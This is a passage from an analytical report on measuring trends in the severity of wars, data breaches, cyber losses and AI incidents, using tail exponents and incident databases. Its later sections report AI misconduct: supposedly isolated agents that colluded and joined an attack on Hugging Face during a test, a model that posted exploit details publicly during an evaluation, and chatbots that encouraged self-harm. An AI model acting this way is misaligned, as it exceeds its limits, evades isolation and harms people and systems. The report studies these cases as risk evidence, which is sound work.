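| Clauset | 95 interstate | Sizes, given the years in which wars began | No detectable change |
| Cunen and colleagues | 95 interstate | All sizes, with one unknown change point | Smaller after about 1950 |
| Fagan and colleagues | All kinds, two lists | All sizes, with any number of change points | Several changes, including about 1910 and 1950 |
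| Spagat and van Weezel | 574 of all kinds | Share above each size, relative to world population | Lower after 1950 |
| Spagat and colleagues | 252 conventional | Number of new wars per year | Lower after 1950 |

Whether the rate of wars has fallen depends on which list of wars is used. The standard list shows no fall in the number of interstate wars per year, but it misses many early wars. The list of conventional wars, which deserves more weight because it is more complete, shows a large fall after 1950.

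Wars were exceptionally severe between about 1910 and 1950 and have been less severe since. It remains unclear whether wars since 1950 have also been less severe than those in the century before 1914. No study has shown a change in the exponent of the far tail of the severity distribution, but the samples are too small to detect any but a very large change.

The chance of another war on the scale of the World Wars is even less certain, because estimating it means extending a curve far beyond the recent data. The largest war since 1945 killed roughly a million people in battle, less than a tenth as many as the Second World War. A lognormal curve fits the tail of the distribution of interstate war sizes about as well as a power law does, but the two can give very different probabilities of a war that kills 10 million or more people.

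Newer data would help only a little. None of these lists of war sizes runs past 2011, and the 2026 study uses interstate wars that began no later than 2003, so all of them omit the war that Russia began in Ukraine in 2022. Adding it would raise the number of large wars since 1940 from five to six. Over the longer period, that is about one every 14 years, close to the previous average of one every 13.

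## Data breaches and cyber losses

A data breach exposes private information that an organisation holds, such as card numbers or medical files. Researchers measure its severity by the number of records exposed or by the money lost. Organisations report hundreds of breaches a year, so a change in the tail should be much easier to confirm than it is for interstate wars, which are so rare that confirmation could take centuries. Researchers still disagree about whether breaches have become worse, partly because lists of breaches are incomplete and partly because the two measures of severity can move in opposite directions.

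An early study, Maillart and Sornette's *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2008), used the simplest form of the marked point process, a changing event rate multiplied by a fixed distribution of sizes. The rate grew explosively until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the distribution of sizes stayed the same from 2000 to 2008.

### Two studies of overlapping records

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, found that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, found that the rate of breaches was stable but the tail of the size distribution was becoming much heavier. Both studies used the list of breaches kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (PRC), a Californian non-profit, and the second merged it with another database.

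| | Edwards and colleagues | Wheatley and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | United States, January 2005 to September 2015 | Worldwide, January 2007 to April 2015 |
| Minimum size | None | 50,000 records |
| Breaches analysed | 2,253 | 619 |
| Model of sizes | Log-normal and a skewed variant | Power law with an upper limit |
| What could change | Typical size | Tail exponent and upper limit |
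| Trend in rate | None | Not significant |
| Trend in severity | None | α fell from 0.57 to 0.37 |

Edwards and colleagues separated malicious breaches, such as hacking, from negligent ones, such as lost laptops. For each type, they modeled the typical size and the daily rate as polynomials in time and used the Bayesian information criterion to choose the degree. The best choice was a constant in all four cases. The median negligent breach exposed 383 records, and the median malicious breach exposed 3,141.

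The study is much better at ruling out a change in rate than a change in size, because breach sizes vary enormously. The fitted curve puts two thirds of malicious breaches between about 120 and 83,000 records. With 781 malicious breaches, the criterion would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a steady trend in size only if the typical breach had grown about fourfold over the decade. A rise of about two thirds in the number of malicious breaches would have been enough for the same chance.

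When breach sizes are heavy-tailed, the number of exposed records can rise sharply from one year to the next without any underlying trend. The security company Symantec reported a 493 percent rise in exposed records from 2012 to 2013, but that figure included a breach first put at 200 million records and later corrected to 3.1 million. The corrected rise was 282 percent, and in simulations with no trend, an increase that large occurred in 17.6 percent of year-to-year comparisons.

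Wheatley and colleagues studied only breaches of more than 50,000 records because these were less than a tenth of events but held over 99 percent of the exposed records. Large breaches are also less likely to be missed. They fitted a power law cut off at a maximum size and let its exponent, α, change by a constant amount each year. With the maximum fixed, they estimated that α was 0.58 at the start of 2007 and fell by 0.027 a year. This model fitted significantly better than one with a constant α (p = 0.006). By this model, the chance that a large breach exposes more than ten million records rose from about 4 percent in 2007 to about 10 percent in 2015. Letting the maximum grow over time improved the fit further.

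As a check that doesn't assume a power law, they fitted straight lines to the quantiles of log-size over time. The median large breach grew by about 8 percent a year and the 90th percentile by about 15 percent, so over the whole period the median roughly doubled and the 90th percentile roughly tripled. Both trends were only just significant (p = 0.03 and 0.04).

The results are therefore compatible. A doubling of the median is too small for the test by Edwards and colleagues to detect reliably, and most of their breaches were far too small to provide evidence about the tail. They also tested breaches of at least 500,000 records and found no trend, but they had only 93 malicious and 121 negligent breaches of that size. If α had drifted as Wheatley and colleagues estimate, the same criterion would have detected it only about one time in five in each group.

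A growing share of foreign breaches may also explain part of the fall in α, and a list of only American breaches would not show this. Wheatley and colleagues describe the worldwide rate of large breaches as stable, with growth of 0.2 percent a year, but the slope they quote is for monthly counts. Their fitted line rises from 5.4 large breaches a month in 2007 to 6.9 in 2015, or about 27 percent, with an uncertainty range from a small fall to a rise of more than 60 percent. Outside the United States the fitted rate doubled (p = 0.02), while the American rate fell slightly. Foreign breaches in the list were about 50 percent larger on average, although a few giant breaches determine such averages.

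Neither model fits the Yahoo breach well. In 2015 Wheatley and colleagues put the largest possible breach at about 200 million records and expected that limit to grow by half in five years. In 2017 Yahoo said that hackers had stolen data from all three billion of its accounts in 2013, ten times the projected limit. Wheatley and colleagues had warned that their method could not foresee such an outlier, and gave Facebook's 1.4 billion users as an example of what was at stake. The log-normal curve fitted by Edwards and colleagues gives a malicious breach as large as Yahoo's about a 0.3 percent chance in three years. A plain power law with α = 0.51 and no maximum, which Wheatley and colleagues had firmly rejected, would produce one every three or four years.

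### Correcting for late reports

Some breaches take years to reach a database. The working paper *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2022) measured this delay in a database of about 111,000 cyber incidents from Advisen, a commercial provider. Victims took 182 days on average (median 33) to notice an incident, and Advisen's staff took another 836 days on average (median 538) to enter it. Recent months therefore always look quiet. Copies of the database from 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2021 each show a decline in incidents in the latest years, and later copies add the missing ones.

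The correction adjusts for the two delays in reverse order. For each month of notice, the model estimates the chance that a missing incident will be entered in each further month, much as a life table gives the chance of dying at each age. It estimates these chances jointly with a smooth trend in the true number of incidents, because a low count could mean either few incidents or slow entry.

Suppose Advisen has entered 40 of the incidents that firms noticed in March, and the model estimates that it will eventually enter 120, so the correction ratio for March is 3. If 10 of the 40 happened in January, the corrected number of January incidents noticed in March is 30. After doing this for every month of notice, Eling and colleagues apply the same model to the delay between an incident and the firm noticing it, to estimate how many January incidents firms have not noticed yet.

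The corrected counts keep rising to April 2021, while the raw counts flatten and fall. A search for change points in the corrected series found six, in November 2011, October 2015, February 2017, September 2018, April 2020 and November 2020. Growth accelerated at the first two, turned into a decline in 2017 and resumed in 2018. When the researchers allowed for dependence between neighbouring months, they found fewer changes but the same general pattern.

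The corrected figures for the last two dates deserve little confidence. Given the median entry delay, by April 2021 the database would hold fewer than half of the incidents noticed in April 2020, so the corrected figure is mostly an estimate. Advisen began collecting in 2007 but entered most of its incidents between 2016 and 2018, so many of the long delays come from staff catching up on old cases. The model allows delays to change over time, but if staff have recently become faster than it assumes, it will overstate the latest growth.

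SAS OpRisk, a database of publicly reported business losses above $100,000, provides a partial check. After a simpler correction, its cyber events also rise slightly, while its operational losses as a whole decline. Because the database leaves out small losses, the rise suggests that the growth does not come only from trivial incidents.

The trend also depends on the kind of incident. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) fits a separate event rate for each type and finds that privacy violations and data breaches fell, while extortion and phishing may have risen. Incidents recorded late can produce a similar fall in the most recent years. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) uses complaints to France's Gendarmerie and finds no significant change in the frequency of very large damages.

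None of these counts is a rate per unit of exposure. Larger firms offer attackers more to steal. Wheatley and colleagues found that the chance of a breach grew with a firm's market value to the power 0.6, and that the size of its largest breaches grew with roughly the same power. If every firm doubled in value, breaches would become about 50 percent more frequent and the largest ones about 60 percent bigger, even if security did not change.

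### Whether typical losses became smaller

Eling and colleagues tested for changes in the whole distribution of loss severity. Their method treats the distribution of losses in each period as one observation. It compares the average distribution, and the spread around it, before and after every possible date, and looks for the date at which these differ most. They found a significant change in three of four data sets, after which the distribution shifted toward smaller losses. They suggest this happened because small firms became exposed to cyber risk and stricter disclosure rules made small losses harder to hide.

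They describe the smaller losses as recent, but the significant changes date from 2003, 2004 and 2007. The only later change, in the PRC's record counts in 2017, was not significant. They also note that few events became public before 2006 and that those were mostly extreme, so the shift could come from the lists including more small cases over time. Their summary figures, in 2021 dollars, show what happened afterwards.

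| Period | SAS: events | SAS: median loss | Advisen: events with a known loss | Advisen: median loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001–2005 | 311 | $3.4 million | 496 | $480,000 |
| 2006–2010 | 837 | $1.3 million | 1,776 | $40,000 |
| 2011–2015 | 643 | $1.5 million | 2,105 | $140,000 |
| 2016–2021 | 868 | $1.8 million | 1,337 | $220,000 |

Both medians fell sharply after 2005 and have risen since. In the Advisen data, the median loss was about five times as large in 2016–2021 as in 2006–2010. A method that estimates a single most likely date of change can pick the early drop and miss a slower rise after it.

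### Heavier for records, lighter for money

Eling and colleagues tested the tail separately. They chose its threshold with two automatic rules and estimated α above it with the Hill estimator.

| Data | Events in the tail | α | Direction of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money lost, Advisen | 211 or 616 | 0.78 or 0.75 | Lighter tail after about 2017 |
| Money lost, SAS | 134 or 97 | 1.06 or 1.10 | Lighter tail, with changes between 2010 and 2015 |
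| Accounts affected, Advisen | 1,089 or 615 | 0.49 or 0.55 | Heavier tail, with a change in 2004 and perhaps 2017–2018 |
| Records breached, PRC | 1,524 or 2,276 | 0.50 or 0.48 | Heavier tail, with changes in 2007–2008 and 2014 |

To test for a change at a given date, they split the events there and divided each side into several consecutive groups. They estimated α in each group and compared the two sides' averages with a t-test, using the scatter between groups to measure chance variation. They repeated this for every month, kept the date with the largest statistic if it passed the critical value, and then searched the periods before and after that date.

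This procedure doesn't assume that events are independent within a group, which is useful for clustered data. But it uses the ordinary critical value for a date fixed in advance, which is too low when the statistic is the largest from more than a hundred monthly tests. The reported simulations all contain real changes, so they measure how well the method finds the right date but not how often it detects a change when there is none. The evidence on monetary losses is also thinner. With 211 events in the tail, the F test would have 80 percent power only if α changed by nearly 50 percent.

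The next version of *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) separated incidents by cause, as Edwards's team had done, and reached a different conclusion. It found that malicious events grew exponentially with no change point, and that the overall distribution of losses did not change significantly. The tail became heavier for malicious events and was unchanged or became lighter for negligent ones. The team later reported that financial losses from malicious events have become more severe since 2018. Every version has found growth in frequency, but the findings about severity have changed between versions.

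### Why the measure of severity matters

The same incidents could plausibly have a heavier tail in records and an unchanged one in money. Suppose a breach of s records costs k × s^b dollars. The cost then exceeds x only if the breach has more than (x/k)^(1/b) records, so

tail exponent of cost = tail exponent of records / b

Edwards and colleagues compared two published values of b. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, used a flat $201 per record, so b = 1 and cost has the same tail as records. A formula by the analyst Jay Jacobs has b = 0.76, so a breach ten times as large costs about six times as much. For 80 million records, the flat rate gives a cost of $16 billion and Jacobs's formula gives about $2 billion. If α is 0.49 for records, the flat rate gives an α of 0.49 for cost and Jacobs's formula gives about 0.65, which is closer to the 0.75 to 0.78 in the Advisen data.

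If b stays fixed, the exponent for cost falls in the same proportion as the exponent for records. If the exponent for records fell from 0.57 to 0.37, the exponent for cost would fall from 0.75 to 0.49. For the exponent for cost to stay at 0.75, b would have to fall from 0.76 to 0.49, so that a tenfold larger breach cost only three times as much. That is possible if stolen records became cheaper to deal with in bulk, for example because a company can reset a billion passwords almost as easily as a million.

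The formula also omits losses that have little to do with records, such as a ransom payment or a week without computers, which can be very expensive even if no records are exposed. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) reports no distinct pattern linking the frequency of events, the size of losses and the number of affected records. If most of the largest financial losses come from extortion and outages, a change in breaches will barely affect the tail of the distribution of financial losses.

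Missing data may be the most important explanation. Of the 111,253 incidents in the Advisen data, 79 percent have a known number of affected accounts but only 5 percent have a known financial loss. If firms disclose losses mainly when a court or regulator forces them to, the loss figures cover a selected minority of incidents, and a change in the law can change which incidents are included.

Defences can reduce severity without changing the number of incidents. In the organisation studied in *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016), incidents became less extreme over time, and lost or stolen devices illustrate why. After the organisation encrypted its disks, a missing laptop no longer exposed its data. The organisation's own log would list as many lost laptops as before, but the losses would be less severe. A public list of breaches might omit the encrypted laptops,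 and so show a falling rate instead. Portable devices were the most common cause of breaches in the PRC data, accounting for 627 of the 2,253.

### Catastrophes, insurance claims and AI

Average losses are a poor guide to severity here too. *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, an article on the European Consortium for Political Research's blog, The Loop, puts the cost of cyber catastrophes from 1998 to 2024 at $326.4 billion. After the latest update, the average per event fell from $14.8 billion to $13.1 billion, which the article interprets as more frequent but less severe events. These figures imply about 25 events, of which the update added four that cost $5.7 billion together, or about $1.4 billion each. In a heavy-tailed record, most events fall well below the average, so four small ones in a row are weak evidence of a change in severity.

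An insurer knows how many policies it has sold, so it can calculate a claim rate per policy. But claims reveal little about the tail, because a policy pays only up to a limit. According to Eling and colleagues, insurers mostly offer cover below $1 million. Suppose an insurer pays losses above $50,000 in full, up to $1 million, and the tail exponent α falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The average payment rises by about 15 percent, from $255,000 to $293,000. The chance that a loss above $50,000 reaches $1 billion rises by a factor of 2.7, but the insured firms bear everything above the limit. Claim severity can therefore look nearly stable while the tail of the underlying losses becomes much heavier.

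None of these studies isolates an effect of AI. The breach records that Edwards's and Wheatley's teams used end in 2015 and the Advisen data in 2021, before AI chatbots came into wide use. The catastrophe figures run to 2024 but do not separate attacks by the tools used. The studies provide at most a baseline for later comparisons, including with incidents that AI systems cause themselves. Even at 76 large breaches a year, detecting a change in the tail such as a fall in α from 0.6 to 0.5 would take about six years of data before the change and six after it, because each period needs 470 events.

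## AI incidents and AI-enabled harm

Recorded AI incidents have grown by about half each year since 2022, while use of AI has grown several times faster. Few entries include a loss figure, so the record can't be used to tell whether the worst incidents are becoming more severe. The reasons to expect a change in severity come mainly from how people use AI systems and from tests of what the systems can do.

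### What the incident database counts

The main public list of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, which collects crowd-sourced news reports and groups all reports about one event into a single entry. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reported that incidents rose 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. The total for 2024 was 233. According to TechRound, the news site Cybernews counted 346 for 2025, another rise of about 50 percent.

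Editors have since added entries faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), a quarterly review by one of the editors, covered 101 new entries for August to October 2025. The next two reviews covered 108 and about 109. The latest batch of entries, for May to July 2026, has 148.

Much of that last jump comes from the editors adding older incidents. Only 56 of the 148 incidents are dated between May and July 2026. Another 35 are dated earlier in 2026, 53 are dated before 2026, and four have no date. Fifteen of the 148 concern Kosovo, because the editor followed up reports about an election there and then searched older local news. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched and do not measure how often harm occurs.

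The database also has no minimum size for incidents. One entry in the latest batch is about a system that skipped and misread graduates' names at a college ceremony, and another is about an alleged AI targeting system in a deadly strike on a primary school. One entry covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's moderation system wrongly banned, while many others cover a single victim. The raw count is therefore not an event rate in the sense used above, which requires a threshold.

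Eight titles in the latest batch state an amount of money, from about $2,000 lost to a voice-cloning scam to $75 million in proceeds from scam networks that used one software platform. The $75 million entry makes up about 97 percent of the total, and only two of the eight amounts exceed $1 million, so even this small sample looks heavy-tailed. That entry dates from 2024, so the largest amount is not among the most recent.

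### Severity scores from a language model

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) run a tracker that adds severity scores to the database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how a language model assigns them. For each incident, the model first summarises the news reports, identifies the harms and sorts the incident by type of risk. Then, in a separate request, it rates how severe the harms were in each of ten categories, such as physical harm and financial loss (MIT now uses 13). The second request contains only the structured list of harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports contributed to errors.

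Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20 percent of incidents had scores one or two points away from a human's. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models agreed with the experts' joint verdict at least as well as the experts agreed with each other. This is a low standard, and ten incidents are too few to test the scores of very severe events.

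Classification errors matter most in the top category, because few events belong there. Suppose 2 percent of 346 incidents, or about seven, are extreme. If the model also puts 2 percent of the others in the top category by mistake, that category will hold about seven real cases and seven errors. A small change in the error rate would then look like a large change in the number of extreme incidents. MIT plans to replace the model and reclassify the whole database, which would avoid a break between old and new scores.

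The scores are also too coarse to show how far the tail extends. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-point scale that draws partly on Mylius's. Its second-highest level runs from about 100 deaths to 1 million, so the score would stay the same if the typical disaster at that level grew from 200 deaths to 200,000.

### Reporting, exposure and hazard

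A rise in the count can have three causes, which Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, try to separate. People may use AI more, each use may be more dangerous, or journalists may report a larger share of incidents. In symbols,

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share recorded

The middle factor is the hazard, the rate of incidents per unit of exposure. If recorded incidents rise by half while exposure grows 4.5-fold and the share of incidents recorded stays the same, the hazard has fallen to a third of its earlier level.

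The share of incidents that get recorded is hard to observe. Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. The OECD (2025), which runs a separate monitor of AI incidents in the news, noted that incidents were getting more media attention but had fallen as a share of all AI news. The decline in share could mean that AI became safer per use, or that journalists found other AI stories more interesting.

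Mengesha and colleagues start with a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm, and over what period. They then estimate total harm and total exposure in two periods. If exposure and harm per exposure both rise, they call the trend escalating. If exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, they call it mitigating. If exposure falls while harm per exposure rises, it is concentrating, and if both fall, it is receding. When the estimates are too uncertain, they leave the trend unclassified.

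Their test case is how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm in conversations with American users who sought support. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase comes from composite entries, one of which reports a statement by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, about the number of its users affected. No comparable entry exists for 2024, so the jump reflects a company's disclosure and is little evidence of whether chatbots became more dangerous.

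The framework allows for such uncertainty by simulating many possible values of each estimate. If the estimates of harm and exposure in each of the two periods could be wrong by a factor of two, the change in harm per exposure could be wrong by a factor of four, so smaller changes are hard to tell from noise. An "escalating" trend in total harm could also come from more events, larger events or both.

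New reporting laws may also distort the record. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report certain serious incidents to authorities, but neither requires the authorities to publish all of them. If officials do publish them, the record will gain large events but few small ones, so the tail of its severity distribution will look heavier even if AI has not changed.

### Incidents per unit of use

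*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), an insurance study, gives the most ambitious estimate of the hazard. It concludes that incidents became much rarer per unit of use while the worst losses appeared to grow. The lead organisation, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI systems and built the study's index itself. Both conclusions suit a seller of insurance, because a falling hazard makes a risk easier to insure and larger worst cases make cover more attractive. The co-authors include academics, insurers and employees of AI companies, and the study notes that being listed does not mean endorsing every claim.

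The company built two indices, each an average of several series scaled to equal 1 in 2023. The incident index combines entries about generative AI in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about accounts they banned and content they removed or reported. The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Google Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on AI models, which counts double.

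By 2025 the incident index had grown roughly 100 percent a year to 3.8, and the usage index roughly 350 percent a year to 19.3. Incidents per unit of use fell to about 20 percent of the 2023 level. When the researchers left out any one series, the 2025 ratio ranged from 11 to 31 percent of the 2023 level. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two series.

These checks show that the result doesn't depend on any one series, but most of the series could be wrong in the same direction. Trout and colleagues suspect that as AI becomes routine, the media report a smaller share of incidents. If that share halved between 2023 and 2025, the true ratio would have fallen to about 39 percent of its 2023 level, not 20 percent. The share would have to drop by four fifths to cancel the whole decline.

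The size of the drop also depends on how use is measured, as the fall in nuclear accidents depended on counting reactors. Business spending grew 25-fold, while database entries about generative AI only roughly doubled. The volume of text overstates growth in use, because newer models produce long chains of reasoning before they answer. The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller drop. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by about 12 percent. OpenAI may also have become better at finding violations, in which case violations per message fell by more.

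The fall in incidents per use is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Trout and colleagues have three annual data points, and they describe the trend without testing it statistically. They also state that the ratio doesn't show how losses are distributed.

### Whether the largest losses are rising

Trout and colleagues rely on selected cases for the claim about severity. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. In 2026 there were more lawsuits over deaths, which Trout and colleagues expect could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

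This sequence doesn't compare the worst losses of each year. The invented refund policy was a memorable incident in 2022, but nobody has shown that it was the costliest. The later cases are legal claims, which may exceed the losses that courts accept. The sequence also depends on which systems are counted. In February 2023, according to another entry in the AI Incident Database, Google's earthquake alerts on Android phones underestimated a major earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The study leaves out that failure because it covers only general-purpose AI, but a wider list of AI incidents would start at a much higher level of severity.

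The number of incidents also rose quickly, which makes larger records likely even if severity hasn't changed, as in Oklahoma. If the number of incidents doubles each year over three years and the severity distribution stays the same, the worst incident has a 57 percent chance of falling in the last year. There is a 38 percent chance that each year's worst incident is more severe than the year before's. With α = 0.75, about the value Eling's team found for cyber losses, four times as many incidents would make the typical largest one about six times as costly.

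A proper test would need a complete list of losses above a fixed size, which no public list of AI incidents provides. Trout and colleagues have evidence that the potential for large losses has grown. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. But such evidence concerns what an AI system could do in the wrong hands, and we can't derive a loss distribution directly from it.

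### How severity could change at a steady count

AI could make the worst events worse without making events more frequent if the number of motivated attackers stays about the same but their tools improve. In the planning model from the terrorism record, α is the rate at which the authorities discover plots divided by the rate at which the possible damage grows. If AI tools made damage grow 25 percent faster and the discovery rate stayed the same, α would fall from 1.4 to about 1.1. Attacks more than 1,000 times the minimum size would become about seven times as frequent, but the total number of attacks above the minimum size would not change.

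There is some evidence that AI gives attackers better tools. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it had intercepted a large-scale cyber attack that used its coding assistant, and the database lists a ransomware operation in July 2026 that a language model reportedly ran. Both cases show that attackers use AI, but neither shows that AI made an attack more damaging. The evidence against comes from an experiment at the research organisation RAND, in which researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reports that access to a language model made little difference to their plans. The experiment dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the much more capable models of 2026.

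Dependence on the same few suppliers could also make the tail of the severity distribution heavier. Three companies provide the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, according to figures that Trout and colleagues cite. Suppose 1,000 firms each run their own system, and each system has a 1 percent chance a year of a serious failure. There will be about ten failures a year, almost always in one firm at a time. Now suppose there are 2,000 firms, and half of each firm's risk comes from a provider that all of them use. There will still be about ten separate failures a year, but once in 200 years, on average, a fault at the provider will hit all 2,000 firms at once.

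Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one company's faulty software update disabled computers around the world, cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. It was not an AI failure, but a fault in a widely used AI model could likewise harm many firms at once. Firms that use the same model needn't all fail together, however. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models, the results varied widely between models of similar capability, apparently because the safeguards differed. If firms add different safeguards to a shared model, some will escape a fault that harms others. A provider can also correct a fault for every customer at once, which shortens the event.

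Safeguards may remove small failures first, as the response to Three Mile Island seems to have done with moderate nuclear accidents. Suppose there are 50 AI failures a year, 45 small and 5 large. If use then quadruples, and better safeguards stop five in six small failures but no large ones, there will still be 50 failures a year, but 20 will be large. Trout and colleagues cite research in which models' capabilities improved faster than their reliability, which would fit this pattern. The share of incidents that MIT attributes to a lack of capability or robustness also fell between 2021 and 2025. But an increase in fraud would lower that share too, and the share of incidents involving fraud and scams rose every year.

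Safety work can also remove the worst failures first. American insurers and doctors pooled data on anaesthesia malpractice claims and used it to develop new safety practices. Deaths and permanent brain damage fell from 56 percent of claims in the 1970s to 32 percent in the 1990s, and the patient death rate fell tenfold. Trout and colleagues use this example to argue for pooling incident data, but it also shows that safeguards don't always leave a heavier tail. The anaesthetists studied deaths and serious injuries directly, whereas AI developers have had few disasters to learn from and so may fix common failures faster than rare ones.

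A single incident can also involve far more AI agents than before. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The AI Incident Database lists all of this as one incident, number 1604, so a count of incidents gives it the same weight as a phone scam that used one cloned voice.

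Using more agents does not necessarily cause more harm. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, so 700 copies amount to far fewer than 700 independent attempts. If the attempts were independent and each had a 0.5 percent chance of finding a way in, at least one would succeed about 97 percent of the time. In one study that Trout and colleagues describe, two agents each spotted the same scam, then agreed with each other without checking it independently. The Hugging Face attack shows that large groups of agents can cooperate on an attack, but how damage grows with the size of the group is unknown.

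### How AI could raise the count or thin the tail

AI may instead increase the number of attackers, and the database so far suggests this. Reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, according to Booth, more than any other kind of incident. The share of incidents caused on purpose has also risen every year since 2021. Cheap tools for cloning voices and faking videos let people commit frauds they could not have managed before. This is a change in rate, and counting incidents above a fixed size would eventually reveal it if reporting stayed the same.

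New attackers could even make the tail look lighter. Suppose there are 50 attacks a year with α = 1, and AI lets 50 less skilled people each make one attack a year, with α = 2. The share of attacks more than 100 times the minimum size would fall from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent, but the number of them each year would rise slightly, from 0.5 to 0.505. An analyst who looked only at the share would conclude that attacks had become milder, although the danger had not fallen. The mixture argument from the terrorism record applies here too, but it leads to a different conclusion because the new attacks are mostly small.

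AI could also strengthen defence and make the tail truly lighter. Anthropic at first restricted access to Mythos so that defenders could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers could use a similar model. Such repairs may prevent the largest attacks in particular, because a flaw in an operating system used by millions of firms can cause more damage than a flaw in one firm's website. In the planning model above, defenders who found plots 25 percent faster would exactly offset attackers whose damage grew 25 percent faster, and α would stay the same. Whether defenders will keep pace depends on how quickly they install repairs, which neither the incident count nor any severity score measures.

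### A steady count with a heavier tail: an illustration

Suppose, using invented figures, that AI causes 50 events a year that each cost more than $1 million, and that their costs follow a power law. The tail exponent α then falls from 1.0 to 0.8 while the event rate stays the same.

| Cost above | Events per year, α = 1.0 | Events per year, α = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 50 | 50 |
| $10 million | 5 | 7.9 |
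| $100 million | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| $1 billion | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| $10 billion | 0.005 | 0.032 |
| $100 billion | 0.0005 | 0.005 |

Events above $10 billion would go from one every 200 years to one every 32 years. The median event would rise only from $2 million to $2.4 million, and the number of events per year would stay the same.

Detecting the fall in α with the F test, at 80 percent power, would take about 315 events before the change and 315 after it, or 6.3 years on each side at 50 events a year. During the 6.3 years after the change, before the analyst had enough data to detect it, the chance of at least one event above $10 billion would be about 18 percent, compared with 3 percent if α had stayed at 1.0.

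These figures assume that the analyst knows when to split the record and has a complete list of losses. If the date of the change is unknown, the CUSUM test would need up to about 510 events on each side of it, or ten years. If the tail became heavier only above $10 million, where there are five events a year, the analyst would need about 63 years on each side. By then, there would be about a 70 percent chance that at least one event above $10 billion had occurred since the change.

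Incomplete records could hide the change in severity. Suppose the list had only half of the events that cost between $1 million and $2 million before the change, and all of them afterward because reporting had improved. As with the incomplete accident list, the missing small events would lower the early estimate of α, here to 0.81. The later estimate would be 0.80. The analyst would report that incidents had risen from about 38 a year to 50 and that severity had stayed the same, when in fact severity had risen and the number of incidents a year had stayed the same.

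### What to watch instead of counts

Exposure is easier to measure than rare disasters, and it changes sooner. Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers share usage data with insurers so that premiums can reflect how much AI a firm uses. For the most severe losses, total use matters less than how that use is arranged. Useful measures include the share of firms that rely on one provider and the number of agents that can move money or change software without a person's approval. If these rise while the incident count stays the same, the potential size of a single failure has probably grown.

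Capability tests can also give an early warning. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete without help has been doubling about every four months, according to research that Trout and colleagues cite. Task length does not measure harm, because longer tasks can be useful and a system that can do harm may never get the chance. The measure is also reaching its limits. METR, which publishes the best-known series, said in May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

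Failures during testing could serve the same purpose as near misses at nuclear plants. They could show how far a system might go even when nobody has suffered a large loss. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview reportedly posted details of an exploit to public websites during one of Anthropic's own evaluations. But MIT classifies no more than a few percent of the database's incidents in any year as occurring before a system's release. Companies also decide which test failures to disclose, so a count of them has the same reporting problem as the incident count.

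Risk models try to combine this evidence. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, review several methods for doing so. One from cybersecurity, Factor Analysis of Information Risk, separately estimates how often attackers try, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much a success costs. The exceedance rate at x is then

attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance that a success costs more than x

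Suppose there are 20 attempts a year on a critical system, 1 percent succeed, and 5 percent of successes cost more than $10 billion. That is an average of one such loss every 100 years. If AI doubled both the chance of success and the share of successes that cost more than $10 billion, the rate would rise to one every 25 years with no change in the number of attempts. Nobody could detect this change from the losses in any reasonable time. But an analyst can count attempts from security logs and measure success rates in controlled tests, which both provide far more data.

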